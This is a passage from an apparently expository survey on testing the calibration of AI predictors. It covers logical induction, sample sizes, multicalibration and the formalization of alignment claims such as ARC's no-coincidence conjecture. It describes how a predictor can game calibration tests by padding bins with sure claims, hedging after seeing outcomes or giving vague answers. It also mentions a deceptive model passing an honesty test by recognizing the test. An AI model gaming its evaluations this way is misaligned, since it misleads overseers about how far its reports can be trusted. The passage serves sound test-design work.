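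A second result covers sequences in which some sentences are true and others false, with no pattern that an efficient method can find. A sentence is decidable if the axioms prove or disprove it. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule that selects infinitely many of them, the fraction of selected sentences that are provable approaches p. The rules may use the market's prices. If such a sequence can be generated efficiently, Pₙ(φₙ) → p. For example, if far-off digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the market's price for the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1. The price of each claim later goes to 0 or 1, once the deductive process has settled the digit.

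Garrabrant and others had proposed a test of this ability, the Benford test, in 2015. It uses a sequence of numbers so large that nobody can calculate their first digits. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, about 30.1% begin with a 1 (the exact figure is the base-10 logarithm of 2). A reasoner passes if its credence that the nth number begins with a 1 approaches that value. A logical inductor passes if the first digits are pseudorandom with that frequency.

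### Calibration and bias in the long run

The calibration theorems do not require the sentences to be pseudorandom. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be any efficiently written sequence of decidable sentences, and let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if the axioms prove φᵢ and 0 if they disprove it. The credence scored for φᵢ is its price on day i.

The bins of an ordinary calibration test have sharp edges, but a trader cannot react abruptly at an edge, so the theorem uses bins with soft ones. For a bin from a to b, both rational numbers, the weight wᵢ is 0 if the price Pᵢ(φᵢ) is outside the bin. Inside, the weight rises in a straight line with the distance from the nearer edge and reaches 1 at distance δᵢ, where the δᵢ are positive rational numbers that a program can list efficiently. (In a very narrow bin it may peak below 1.) The weighted frequency of truth in the bin, up to day n, is

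Fₙ = (sum of wᵢ × Thm(φᵢ) for i ≤ n) / (sum of wᵢ for i ≤ n).

Suppose the weights sum to infinity, so the bin never stops filling. Then, by the recurring calibration theorem, if Fₙ converges, its limit lies between a and b, inclusive. If Fₙ does not converge, it still has a limit point in that range, a number it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. So if the market keeps returning credences near 80%, about 80% of those sentences are true in the long run, provided the fraction that are true converges.

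A market can be well calibrated in a bin because its errors cancel out. Suppose it gives 0.8 to every sentence, and all the even-numbered sentences are true but only 60% of the odd-numbered ones are. Then 80% of the sentences are true, so calibration is perfect, even though the market's credences are 0.2 too low for the even-numbered sentences and 0.2 too high for the odd-numbered ones.

A theorem called recurring unbiasedness rules this out. It allows any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity, as long as an efficient program can specify each one as a continuous function of the prices so far. The weights might select the even-numbered sentences, the sentences about primes, or those whose price has recently risen. The average bias is

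Bₙ = (sum of wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Thm(φᵢ)) for i ≤ n) / (sum of wᵢ for i ≤ n).

The theorem is that 0 is always a limit point of Bₙ, so if Bₙ converges, it converges to 0. Therefore, no efficient method of selecting sentences can reveal a bias that converges to a nonzero value. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weights select a bin.

### Good credences that look badly calibrated

Both theorems become weaker when the frequency of truth never settles, and Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence, which they call *clusters*, to show why they must. The first cluster has one sentence, and each later cluster is ten times as large as the one before. Every sentence in cluster k claims that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) already has far too many digits to write down. If nobody can predict these digits,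 the right credence for every sentence in a late cluster is 0.5 until somebody has had time to calculate the digit.

The first nine clusters contain 111,111,111 sentences in total, and the tenth contains a billion. If the tenth digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences through that cluster are true, whatever the earlier digits were. A reasoner who has always answered 0.5 then has an expected calibration error of at least 0.4 on more than a billion claims. If the next digit is odd, the eleventh cluster adds ten billion false sentences, and at most 10% of the total are then true. The calibration error is again at least 0.4, but in the opposite direction.

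A reasoner who answered 0.95 to everything would look very well calibrated at the end of cluster 10, with an error of at most 0.05, and very badly calibrated at the end of cluster 11. But she was never better informed than the reasoner who answered 0.5. The billion outcomes in cluster 10 are copies of one fact, so they are no better evidence about a reasoner's calibration than a single coin toss.

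For a reasoner who answers 0.5, the fraction of true sentences equals her credence only momentarily, as it swings back and forth across 0.5. Recurring calibration and recurring unbiasedness can guarantee no more than this on such a sequence. However, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's prices for the *clusters* sentences do approach 0.5 if the digits are hard to predict. They do so by extending the theorem about pseudorandom sequences, checking frequencies only on selections spread thinly enough for earlier answers to become known along the way.

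The same idea gives the strongest of the calibration theorems, unbiasedness from feedback. It uses a deferral function f, which sets how long to wait between scored predictions. For every n, f(n) must be greater than n, and a program must be able to calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Take an efficiently written sequence of decidable sentences and weights of the kind that recurring unbiasedness allows. Suppose that there is a strictly increasing deferral function f such that

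- only sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3), … have weights above zero, and
- a program can decide sentence number f(n) in time O(f(n + 1)), that is, in at most a fixed multiple of f(n + 1) steps.

Then Bₙ → 0, so the average bias converges to zero instead of only returning to it from time to time. The conditions ensure that the outcome of each scored prediction can be worked out before the market makes the next one.

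The necessary waits can be very long. If deciding sentence i takes 2ⁱ steps, one can score sentences 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the next is number 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. For *clusters*, the theorem applies if one scores a single sentence and then ignores the rest until the day number exceeds the time needed to calculate that digit of π. Prompt feedback is easier to arrange for statements that a later computation will settle. Nobody can plan such a schedule for famous conjectures, because nobody knows how long a resolution will take.

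### What the theorems do not give

All these results concern limits. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error, the market stays within that margin after some day, which may be extremely far off.

*Logical Induction* also proves that no computable rule can determine how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule took a sentence and a margin such as 0.01 and returned a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 0.99 if it was a theorem. One could then search for a proof while checking, for each margin, the prices after the day the rule returned. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would find a proof. If not, its price would settle below 1 and eventually violate the rule's bound for some margin, which would show that no proof exists. This procedure would determine for every sentence whether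 it is provable, which no program can do.

If a program can only approach a probability in the limit, as a logical inductor does with its prices, nobody can tell at a finite stage how close the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Scientists also rely on statistical methods whose guarantees are exact only for infinitely large samples, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* points out that they have guarantees about how fast the error of those methods shrinks.

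The theorems also imply nothing about a particular credence on a particular day. If someone changes all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one day's mistakes. The same is true if its prices for the first billion days are nonsense. A credence of 0.7 in a named conjecture could come from one of these bad days, and knowing that the predictor satisfies the criterion would not make that less likely.

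The algorithm is also far too slow to run. For each candidate list of prices, it checks the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations, and each extra sentence doubles that number. A user also cannot direct the computation to a question of interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

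### Sentences the axioms do not decide

The calibration theorems apply only to sequences of decidable sentences. For independent sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove weaker properties. The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, disprovable sentences get 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

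Logical inductors are also non-dogmatic, meaning that the price of a sentence converges to 1 only if the axioms prove it and to 0 only if they disprove it. Suppose the price of an independent sentence fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar. No proof would ever rule out that each share was worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

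Non-dogmatism protects against unfounded certainty but does not make the credences accurate. A limiting price of 0.001 for a true independent sentence would satisfy both coherence and non-dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues do find a minimum for the limiting price, C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This minimum falls steeply as κ grows. It is about a millionth of C for a 20-bit program, and a precise claim about an AI training scheme would probably need a much longer one.

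If ARC is right that its no-coincidence conjecture is true and independent of ZFC, the credence that a logical inductor learning from ZFC proofs assigns to the conjecture will converge to a value below 1. The calibration theorems don't determine that value.

### Later work

Garrabrant and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether a more limited system would be good at learning logical patterns. It would cover a limited area of reasoning, use only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent.

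Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a related theory about choices. An agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, states how much reward it expects, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A set of hypotheses competes for its trust, each recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent is rational in the sense of the theory if it satisfies two conditions:

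- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must have tried the hypothesis's recommendations, and on those trials the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a far-off binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. If it cannot predict the digits, it learns to take the 0.6 almost every time. If the sure reward is 0.4 instead, it learns to bet on the digit.

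Such an agent needs much less computation than a logical inductor. Before each decision, hypotheses bid the reward they predict in an auction. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that bid too much run out of money. Small regular allowances let them bid again. If each hypothesis needs time proportional to g(t) at step t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, time proportional to g(t) is not enough.

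Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a version of their criterion would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. Their agent also learns from a reward after every choice, so it cannot learn from a bet on a conjecture that nobody resolves. Like those of logical induction, their guarantees hold only in the limit. For example, an agent must eventually bet at even odds on unpredictable binary digits of π, but it need not do so at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell people in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

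Researchers still use the 2016 criterion as a theoretical model. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate has just two states of knowledge, proof or no proof. A logical inductor could let it assign probabilities to what an unfamiliar program will do while it is still searching for a proof.

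### A standard for trained predictors, or only an existence proof?

One reason to use logical induction as a standard is that, unlike LawZero's ideal posterior, it explains why an intermediate credence can be right for a predictor with limited computing time: no efficient method could keep profiting by betting against it. Garrabrant and colleagues also required only that the prices be computable and hard to exploit. Calibration and other properties, including coherence in the limit, followed from those requirements, which is some reason to think they have identified something general about good reasoning.

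Logical induction is impractical, but it may still be useful as an ideal. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, cannot be computed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is nonetheless common in statistics and machine learning. They hope engineers will be able to relate practical methods for reasoning about logic to logical induction in a similar way.

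Under the literal definition, however, a neural network with fixed weights cannot be a logical inductor, even if it gives consistent answers to every question. A logical inductor's credences must give every theorem probability 1 in the limit, and the network's credences are already at their limit because they never change. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that no program can compute probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that give every theorem probability 1 and obey the other laws of probability. Some trader can therefore exploit the network. For example, if it gives a theorem probability 0.95, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 5 cents each time.

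Developers could avoid this by retraining the network on new theorems forever, or by giving it ever more computing time. But the criterion would then apply to the endless series of versions, and any version that someone used could still be poorly calibrated. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also lacks upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve and usable estimates of how much computation it needs. The theory therefore cannot show whether a network's credences are good for its size.

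Logical induction shows that a predictor with these calibration properties can exist, but it does not guarantee that a trained predictor has them. It is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Researchers could give a set of simple trading programs a predictor's credences in some resolved claims, let them look for profitable rules, and then check whether those rules still make money on other resolved claims. If a rule such as "buy whenever the statement is short and the credence is below 0.3" still made money, it would expose a bias that an overall calibration score might miss. If no rule made money, the predictor would have passed only against those traders and on those claims. Researchers should also count closely related claims as one, as the *clusters* example shows.

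## How many resolved claims a calibration test needs, and how it can be gamed

Suppose a predictor gives credences of at least 0.99 to 300 independent claims, and all 300 turn out to be true. Its error rate on such claims could still be nearly 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so researchers can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. After n independent claims without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Supporting a credence of 0.999 this way takes 3,000 claims, and 0.9999 takes 30,000.

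A good predictor can easily fail such a test. One that is perfectly calibrated at 0.99 makes three errors in 300 claims on average, so it has only a 5% chance of making none. Even a predictor with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one error about a quarter of the time. If researchers allow one error, they need about 473 claims to support the same 1% bound.

### Claims that stand or fall together

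The 3/n bound assumes independent claims, but resolved claims often come in groups, such as special cases of one theorem or lemmas from one paper. A predictor that misjudges one claim in a group will probably misjudge others. For groups of m claims whose errors have correlation r, the usual correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 300 claims count as 100 and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. With a correlation of 1, they count as 60 and the bound is 5%. (*Clusters* is the extreme case, where a billion claims count as one.)

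This correction is rough because the formula was designed for the variance of an average. A test without errors also gives no information about r, so researchers have to choose r on other grounds.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model for the probability that it would solve each of a set of open problems in geometric analysis, then let it try. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so those five successes are closer to two independent successes.

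### Small bins

Expected calibration error tends to overstate miscalibration when bins are small. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to claims that each have an independent 50% chance of being true. In a bin of 20 such claims, the gap between 0.5 and the fraction that are true averages 0.088 by chance alone, and in a bin of 200 it averages 0.028. The measure takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of canceling out.

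In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 examples and 15 equal-width bins. The measured calibration error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. This bias was smaller when every bin held the same number of examples. Using very few bins can make the measured error too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of claims.

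Sometimes the miscalibration is too large for binning to matter. In the main analysis by Khaitan and colleagues, the model's forecasts for 87 problems averaged 0.617, but it solved nine, or 10%. The expected calibration error was 0.513. With the same bins, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have had an average error of about 0.08 if the outcomes were independent. The model was forecasting its own success, so these forecasts don't measure its credences that the conjectures were true.

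### The highest credences

The five bins in that study contained 42, 19, 17, 8 and 1 problems, in order of increasing confidence. The model failed to solve the only problem in the top bin, to which it had assigned a probability of 0.9. One outcome is almost no evidence about how well calibrated forecasts of 0.9 are, yet safety decisions depend mostly on probabilities of 0.9 or higher.

Suppose that deploying an AI system gains 1 unit if a certain safety claim is true and loses 999 if it is false. Deployment is worthwhile only if the claim's probability is above 0.999. Now suppose a test has 10,000 claims, and the predictor assigns a probability slightly above 0.999 to 100 of them, five of which are false. Those 100 claims add only about 0.0005 to the expected calibration error. But someone who relied on the predictions to deploy 100 systems, one for each claim, would gain 95 units and lose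 4,995.

Researchers should therefore report the predictor's record at the highest credences separately, with its own error bound. That record will often cover few claims, because a cautious predictor seldom gives a credence of 0.999 to a difficult claim.

### Repairing a bin with sure claims

A forecaster can improve her calibration by pretending to be unsure. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence in blocks of three, where each block has a coin toss, an outcome that is certain to be 0 and one that is certain to be 1. In a mathematical version, each block could consist of the claims that a digit of π she can't predict is even, that 1 + 1 = 3 and that 1 + 1 = 2.

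In each block, an honest forecaster gives 0.5 to the claim that the digit is even, 0 to "1 + 1 = 3" and 1 to "1 + 1 = 2". After 1,000 blocks, perhaps 520 of the digits are even, so her 0.5 bin is slightly off. A dishonest forecaster also gives 0.5 to the claim about the digit, but she waits to learn the digit before answering the other two. If it is even, she gives 0.5 to "1 + 1 = 3", and if it is odd, she gives 0.5 to "1 + 1 = 2". Her 0.5 bin then gets one true and one false claim from every block, so her calibration is perfect, but her Brier score is 0.167, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's 0.083.

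Haghtalab and colleagues propose scoring only a random selection of the forecasts, so that the forecaster cannot know which past errors to cancel. In their setting, this largely removes the benefit of forecasting dishonestly.

A predictor can also make a miscalibrated bin look calibrated without seeing any outcomes. Suppose it gives 0.9 to 100 hard claims, of which only 80 are true. If it also gives 0.9 to 100 routine claims that it could be sure are true, then 180 of the 200 claims are true and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. LawZero wants a predictor with no motive to fool its testers, but training that rewarded low calibration error could produce the same pattern without any motive.

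### Calibration without knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate the idea with an easier test, which only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. The forecaster keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes. She forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive and 0.5 when it is zero. This keeps the total between -0.5 and 0.5, so after 1,000 events her average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency.

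Calibration is harder because the frequencies have to match at each credence, and no deterministic rule can guarantee this. If events happen exactly when their forecasts are below 0.5, the forecaster is badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing her forecasts partly at random, so that the outcomes cannot be arranged to contradict them.

Later results cover many tests besides calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved an early version of a theorem that he and Olszewski extended in 2008. They call a test future-independent if its verdict at any time depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to then. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with probability at least 1 − ε, then someone who knows nothing can pass it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero, whatever the outcomes are and however many the tester collects.

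The theorem has several conditions:

- The forecaster knows the test in advance.
- She may choose her forecasting method at random.
- Her method may use every earlier outcome when making the next forecast.
- The tester assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise.

Some tests avoid this problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, require the forecaster to say beforehand what she would predict after every possible history, including histories that never occur. No way of choosing a method at random guarantees passing their test, although they don't claim that an ignorant forecaster would probably fail it. They also mention work by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra on a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that forecasters cannot manipulate if the order of the outcomes carries no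 information. Testers could meet that condition by shuffling the claims.

### A fixed predictor and a hidden test set

These theorems do not apply directly to a predictor that gives all its credences before seeing any outcomes. Such a predictor's expected calibration error is 1 minus its average credence if every claim in the hidden set is true, and its average credence if every claim is false. These two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and no method of setting credences in advance can guarantee calibration on every possible hidden set. Haghtalab and colleagues' dishonest forecaster also needs to see outcomes as she goes.

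Testers lose this protection if they reuse the set and release the results each time, because developers can adjust the predictor between rounds. Foster and Vohra's sequential setting also applies again if the predictor keeps learning as conjectures are resolved.

Even on a hidden set used only once, a predictor can still game the test by mixing sure claims with hard ones or by giving vague answers. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that on every previously known calibration measure, a predictor never does worse by replacing all its credences with their average, whatever the outcomes. On some of these measures, a predictor that states the true probabilities can do much worse than one that always answers 0.5.

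The replacement measure splits the credences into two bins at a randomly chosen boundary. To calculate it, add up the differences between credences and outcomes in each bin, square each total, and divide the sum of the two squares by the square of the number of claims. The measure is the average of this result over all boundaries. Its expected value is lowest when the credences are the true probabilities. But on large samples it also approaches zero for a predictor that assigns the correct base rate to every claim, so it doesn't show how much a predictor knows.

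### Scores that reward knowledge

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true credences. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, recall that the score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between credences and frequencies, and the refinement part is the error that would remain if every credence were replaced by the frequency in its bin. For the ten claims about primes, the predictor's score of 0.165 is 0.005 for calibration plus 0.16 for refinement. The forecaster who always answered 0.5 scored 0.25, all of it from refinement. Since a forecaster can always make her calibration part small, Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that testers looking for expertise should use the Brier score rather than the calibration part alone.

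A weakness of the Brier score is that it gives a false claim almost the same penalty at a credence of 0.99 (0.980) as at 0.9999 (0.9998). The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same two mistakes receive penalties of 4.6 and 9.2.

Testers can also derive a proper score from the decision at hand. In the deployment example, the penalty would be 999 for deploying on a false claim, −1 for deploying on a true one and 0 for not deploying. Foster and Hart prove that good ordinary calibration carries over to every bounded score of this kind, but their bound on the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. A small ordinary calibration error may therefore still be too large for this decision.

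A calibration test should also report discrimination as a separate figure. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested had a discrimination of 0.714, although its probabilities were far too high. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. Those forecasts could help someone choose which problems to try first, but they were too inaccurate to use as actual probabilities of success.

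### Calibration within groups

Proper scores and discrimination figures don't show where a predictor is miscalibrated. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to stop algorithms from treating everyone in a disadvantaged group alike. For example, a lender might assign every member of a group the group's average probability of repaying a loan, which is calibrated for the group but unfair to its most reliable members.

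A predictor is α-calibrated on a group of resolved claims if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, the fraction that are true among the remaining claims given each credence v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on each of them. The groups may overlap, so one claim could belong to number theory, short statements and statements about all whole numbers. The predictor whose overconfidence was hidden by giving 0.9 to routine claims would fail for any α below 0.1 if the routine and hard claims were separate groups.

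Testers have to define the groups without looking at the outcomes. Otherwise they could choose the claims that the predictor got wrong, and every fallible predictor would fail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest using every sufficiently large group that some limited type of computation can identify. They also prove that making a predictor multicalibrated reduces its accuracy little, if at all.

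The main difficulty is getting enough data. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) shows that the number of claims needed to check every group and bin grows as 1/(ε²γψ), apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error in each estimate, γ is the smallest group's share of all claims, and ψ is the smallest bin's share of its group.

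Suppose there are 100 groups with ten bins each, and γ and ψ are both 0.1, so the smallest combination of group and bin contains 1% of the claims. A standard bound requires about 2,100 claims in each combination to estimate all 1,000 frequencies to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, or about 210,000 claims in total. Checking only one combination would still take about 740 claims from it. Adding more groups therefore raises the required total fairly little, but making the smallest groups smaller raises it a lot.

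Training a multicalibrated predictor can take even more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε³. For ordinary calibration, the number needed grows as 1/ε², because always forecasting the estimated base rate is enough.

Testing high credences requires a large sample in every group. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in every one of 20 groups, testers need about 600 independent high-credence claims per group, or 12,000 in total, with no errors among them. If resolved alignment conjectures were one of the groups, testers would need about 600 of them.

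## From informal alignment claims to formal statements that can be scored

Testers can score a credence only if the claim is definitely true or false, but many alignment claims begin as slogans. Before a computer can check a proof or disproof, somebody has to turn the slogan into a formal statement in a language such as Lean. The formal statement may differ from what people meant by the slogan, and this difference is called the formalization gap.

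Small slips can spoil even Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes:

- A missing hypothesis. Without "greater than 4", the conjecture is false, because 2 is not the sum of two odd primes.
- A wrong quantifier. "Some pair of odd primes adds up to every even number greater than 4" is false, because a pair has only one sum.
- A vacuous condition. "Every even number greater than 4 and less than 6 is the sum of two odd primes" is true, because there are no such numbers.

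A theorem about AI may also describe an idealized agent or environment, such as a reasoner with unlimited computing power, when the real question is about a trained network. Or it may depend on a safety term that has no agreed definition, such as "honest" or "harmful". Proofreading the Lean code solves neither problem, because the code may match the author's written claim exactly and still have either one.

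### From a belief about explanations to a conjecture about circuits

The no-coincidence conjecture, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated in 2023, shows how much an informal claim can change when it is formalized. It began as ARC's belief that something in a trained network's structure must explain its good performance. Some researchers shared this intuition and others did not. Because it is hard to argue about whether such an informal claim is true, ARC looked for a precise claim that would keep the main idea.

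The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit C and a hint π, such that

1. if P(C) is true, V accepts C with some hint whose length is polynomial in the size of C, and
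2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no such hint.

When n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each of these inputs would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in twenty zeros, so about a million should. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or less than 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the size that ARC suggests, so chance alone should not produce even one with the property.

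Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short hint can convey. Its researchers report that small circuits sampled from those with the property had very obvious structure, but it is not yet known whether large ones do too.

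### Versions that were true for the wrong reason

ARC first tried circuits with a single output bit, where the surprising property was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always have a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. V could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any hint. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the surprising property was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because an all-zero output may be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

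Before considering circuits, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried a version about triangles in random networks. With three groups of 10,000 points, and each possible link between groups present with probability 0.01, the expected number of triangles is about a million. A network with well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. The corresponding no-coincidence statement turned out to be true, but ARC found the reason uninteresting and concluded that the setting was too simple. A predictor that had given this statement a credence of 0.95 would have scored well without providing much information about neural networks.

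The Alignment Research Center considers the current conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A high credence in the conjecture should therefore include some probability that it is true but irrelevant to the informal claim it was meant to capture.

A commenter noticed that the published wording omits a restriction. Condition 2 should cover only circuits for which P(C) is false. ARC describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short, checkable proof of this. The post says that changing 99% to 100% would make the two equivalent, but read literally, the 100% version contradicts itself, because the bit-flipping circuit must have a hint and must not have one. The omission is harmless at 99% as long as very few random circuits have the property.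 *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* includes the missing restriction.

In a footnote arguing that P(C) is hard to decide, the Alignment Research Center reverses a condition. It builds a reversible circuit C′ from an ordinary circuit C and states that P(C′) is true if and only if some input makes C output 1. The correct condition is that no input makes C output 1. If x makes C output 1, then C′ leaves any input beginning with x unchanged, including one that ends in zeros, so P(C′) is false. Changing "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable" fixes the argument, but anyone who translated the sentence into Lean as written would have a false statement.

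### What the conjecture leaves out

ARC wants the hint to point out structure in the circuit, but the conjecture requires only that V accept it, so the hint doesn't have to be an explanation. V's acceptance also doesn't prove that the circuit has the property. For example, among circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest, about 37% have the property by chance, so V must accept those. It will probably accept the other 63% too, since they share the same visible structure.

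The conjecture also concerns only whether a hint exists, and finding it may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center accepts that if a model's weights could be scrambled this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It plans instead to record structure during training, which the conjecture does not cover.

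Finally, the circuits are random, unlike the trained networks of interest. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) calls the circuits "a nice toy model" and proposes replacing them with randomly initialized neural networks. The surprising property would be that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output.

This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. For deep and sufficiently wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that this happens exactly when the activation function (the step each neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU doesn't, because outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes it qualify. These networks are closer to real AI systems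 than reversible circuits are, but they are untrained.

Dunbar and Aaronson say that proving the original conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, and that disproving it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. Both inferences depend on how closely the circuits resemble trained networks, which the conjecture does not address.

### Status in late 2026

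The conjecture still appears to be open, and it may stay open if it is independent of ZFC. ARC had stopped working on it directly by early 2025, though it described its belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for its research agenda.

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe a newer focus for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. They imagine training a model to avoid outputs that a detector classifies as catastrophic, while searching for inputs that still produce them. They call their matching sampling principle a semi-formalization of the belief behind their research. Under this principle, a "mechanistic" estimate, based on the network's internals, can do at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. But in June 2026 an ARC researcher wrote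 that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

The same account lists the no-coincidence principle among the oldest parts of the agenda. It describes ARC's ideas about finding and encoding structure as half-baked, because the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. According to *Returning to ARC*, the organization's new executive director plans to spend most of the next six months on the agenda.

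### Claims with no single formal version

The claim that "this training scheme yields an honest model" is much harder to formalize. It could mean that the model never asserts what it believes to be false, but this requires a definition of what a neural network believes. It could also mean that at least 99% of the model's answers to a fixed list of questions are true. Testers can check this, but a deceptive model could pass by recognizing the test. Bengio and colleagues define honesty in a way that excludes strategic answers, but a predictor can meet their definition and still be wrong often.

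A training scheme could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. "Yields" is also vague, since it could mean every training run or 99% of them. Until someone chooses a reading, a credence of 0.7 in the claim does not refer to a definite event, so no later discovery would let anyone score it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar difficulty with mechanistic anomaly detection, the hope that understanding why a model performs well would let people notice when it performs well for the wrong reasons. An ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it.

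Ordinary mathematics has milder cases. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a problem of Paul Erdős, number 741 in an online collection, that depends on the "density" of sets of whole numbers. A set's density is the value that the fraction of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If the fraction doesn't approach a single value, mathematicians can use its highest or lowest long-run value instead, called the upper or lower density. An AI agent proved that the same English sentence is false if it means exact density and true if it means upper density. The version for lower density remains open.

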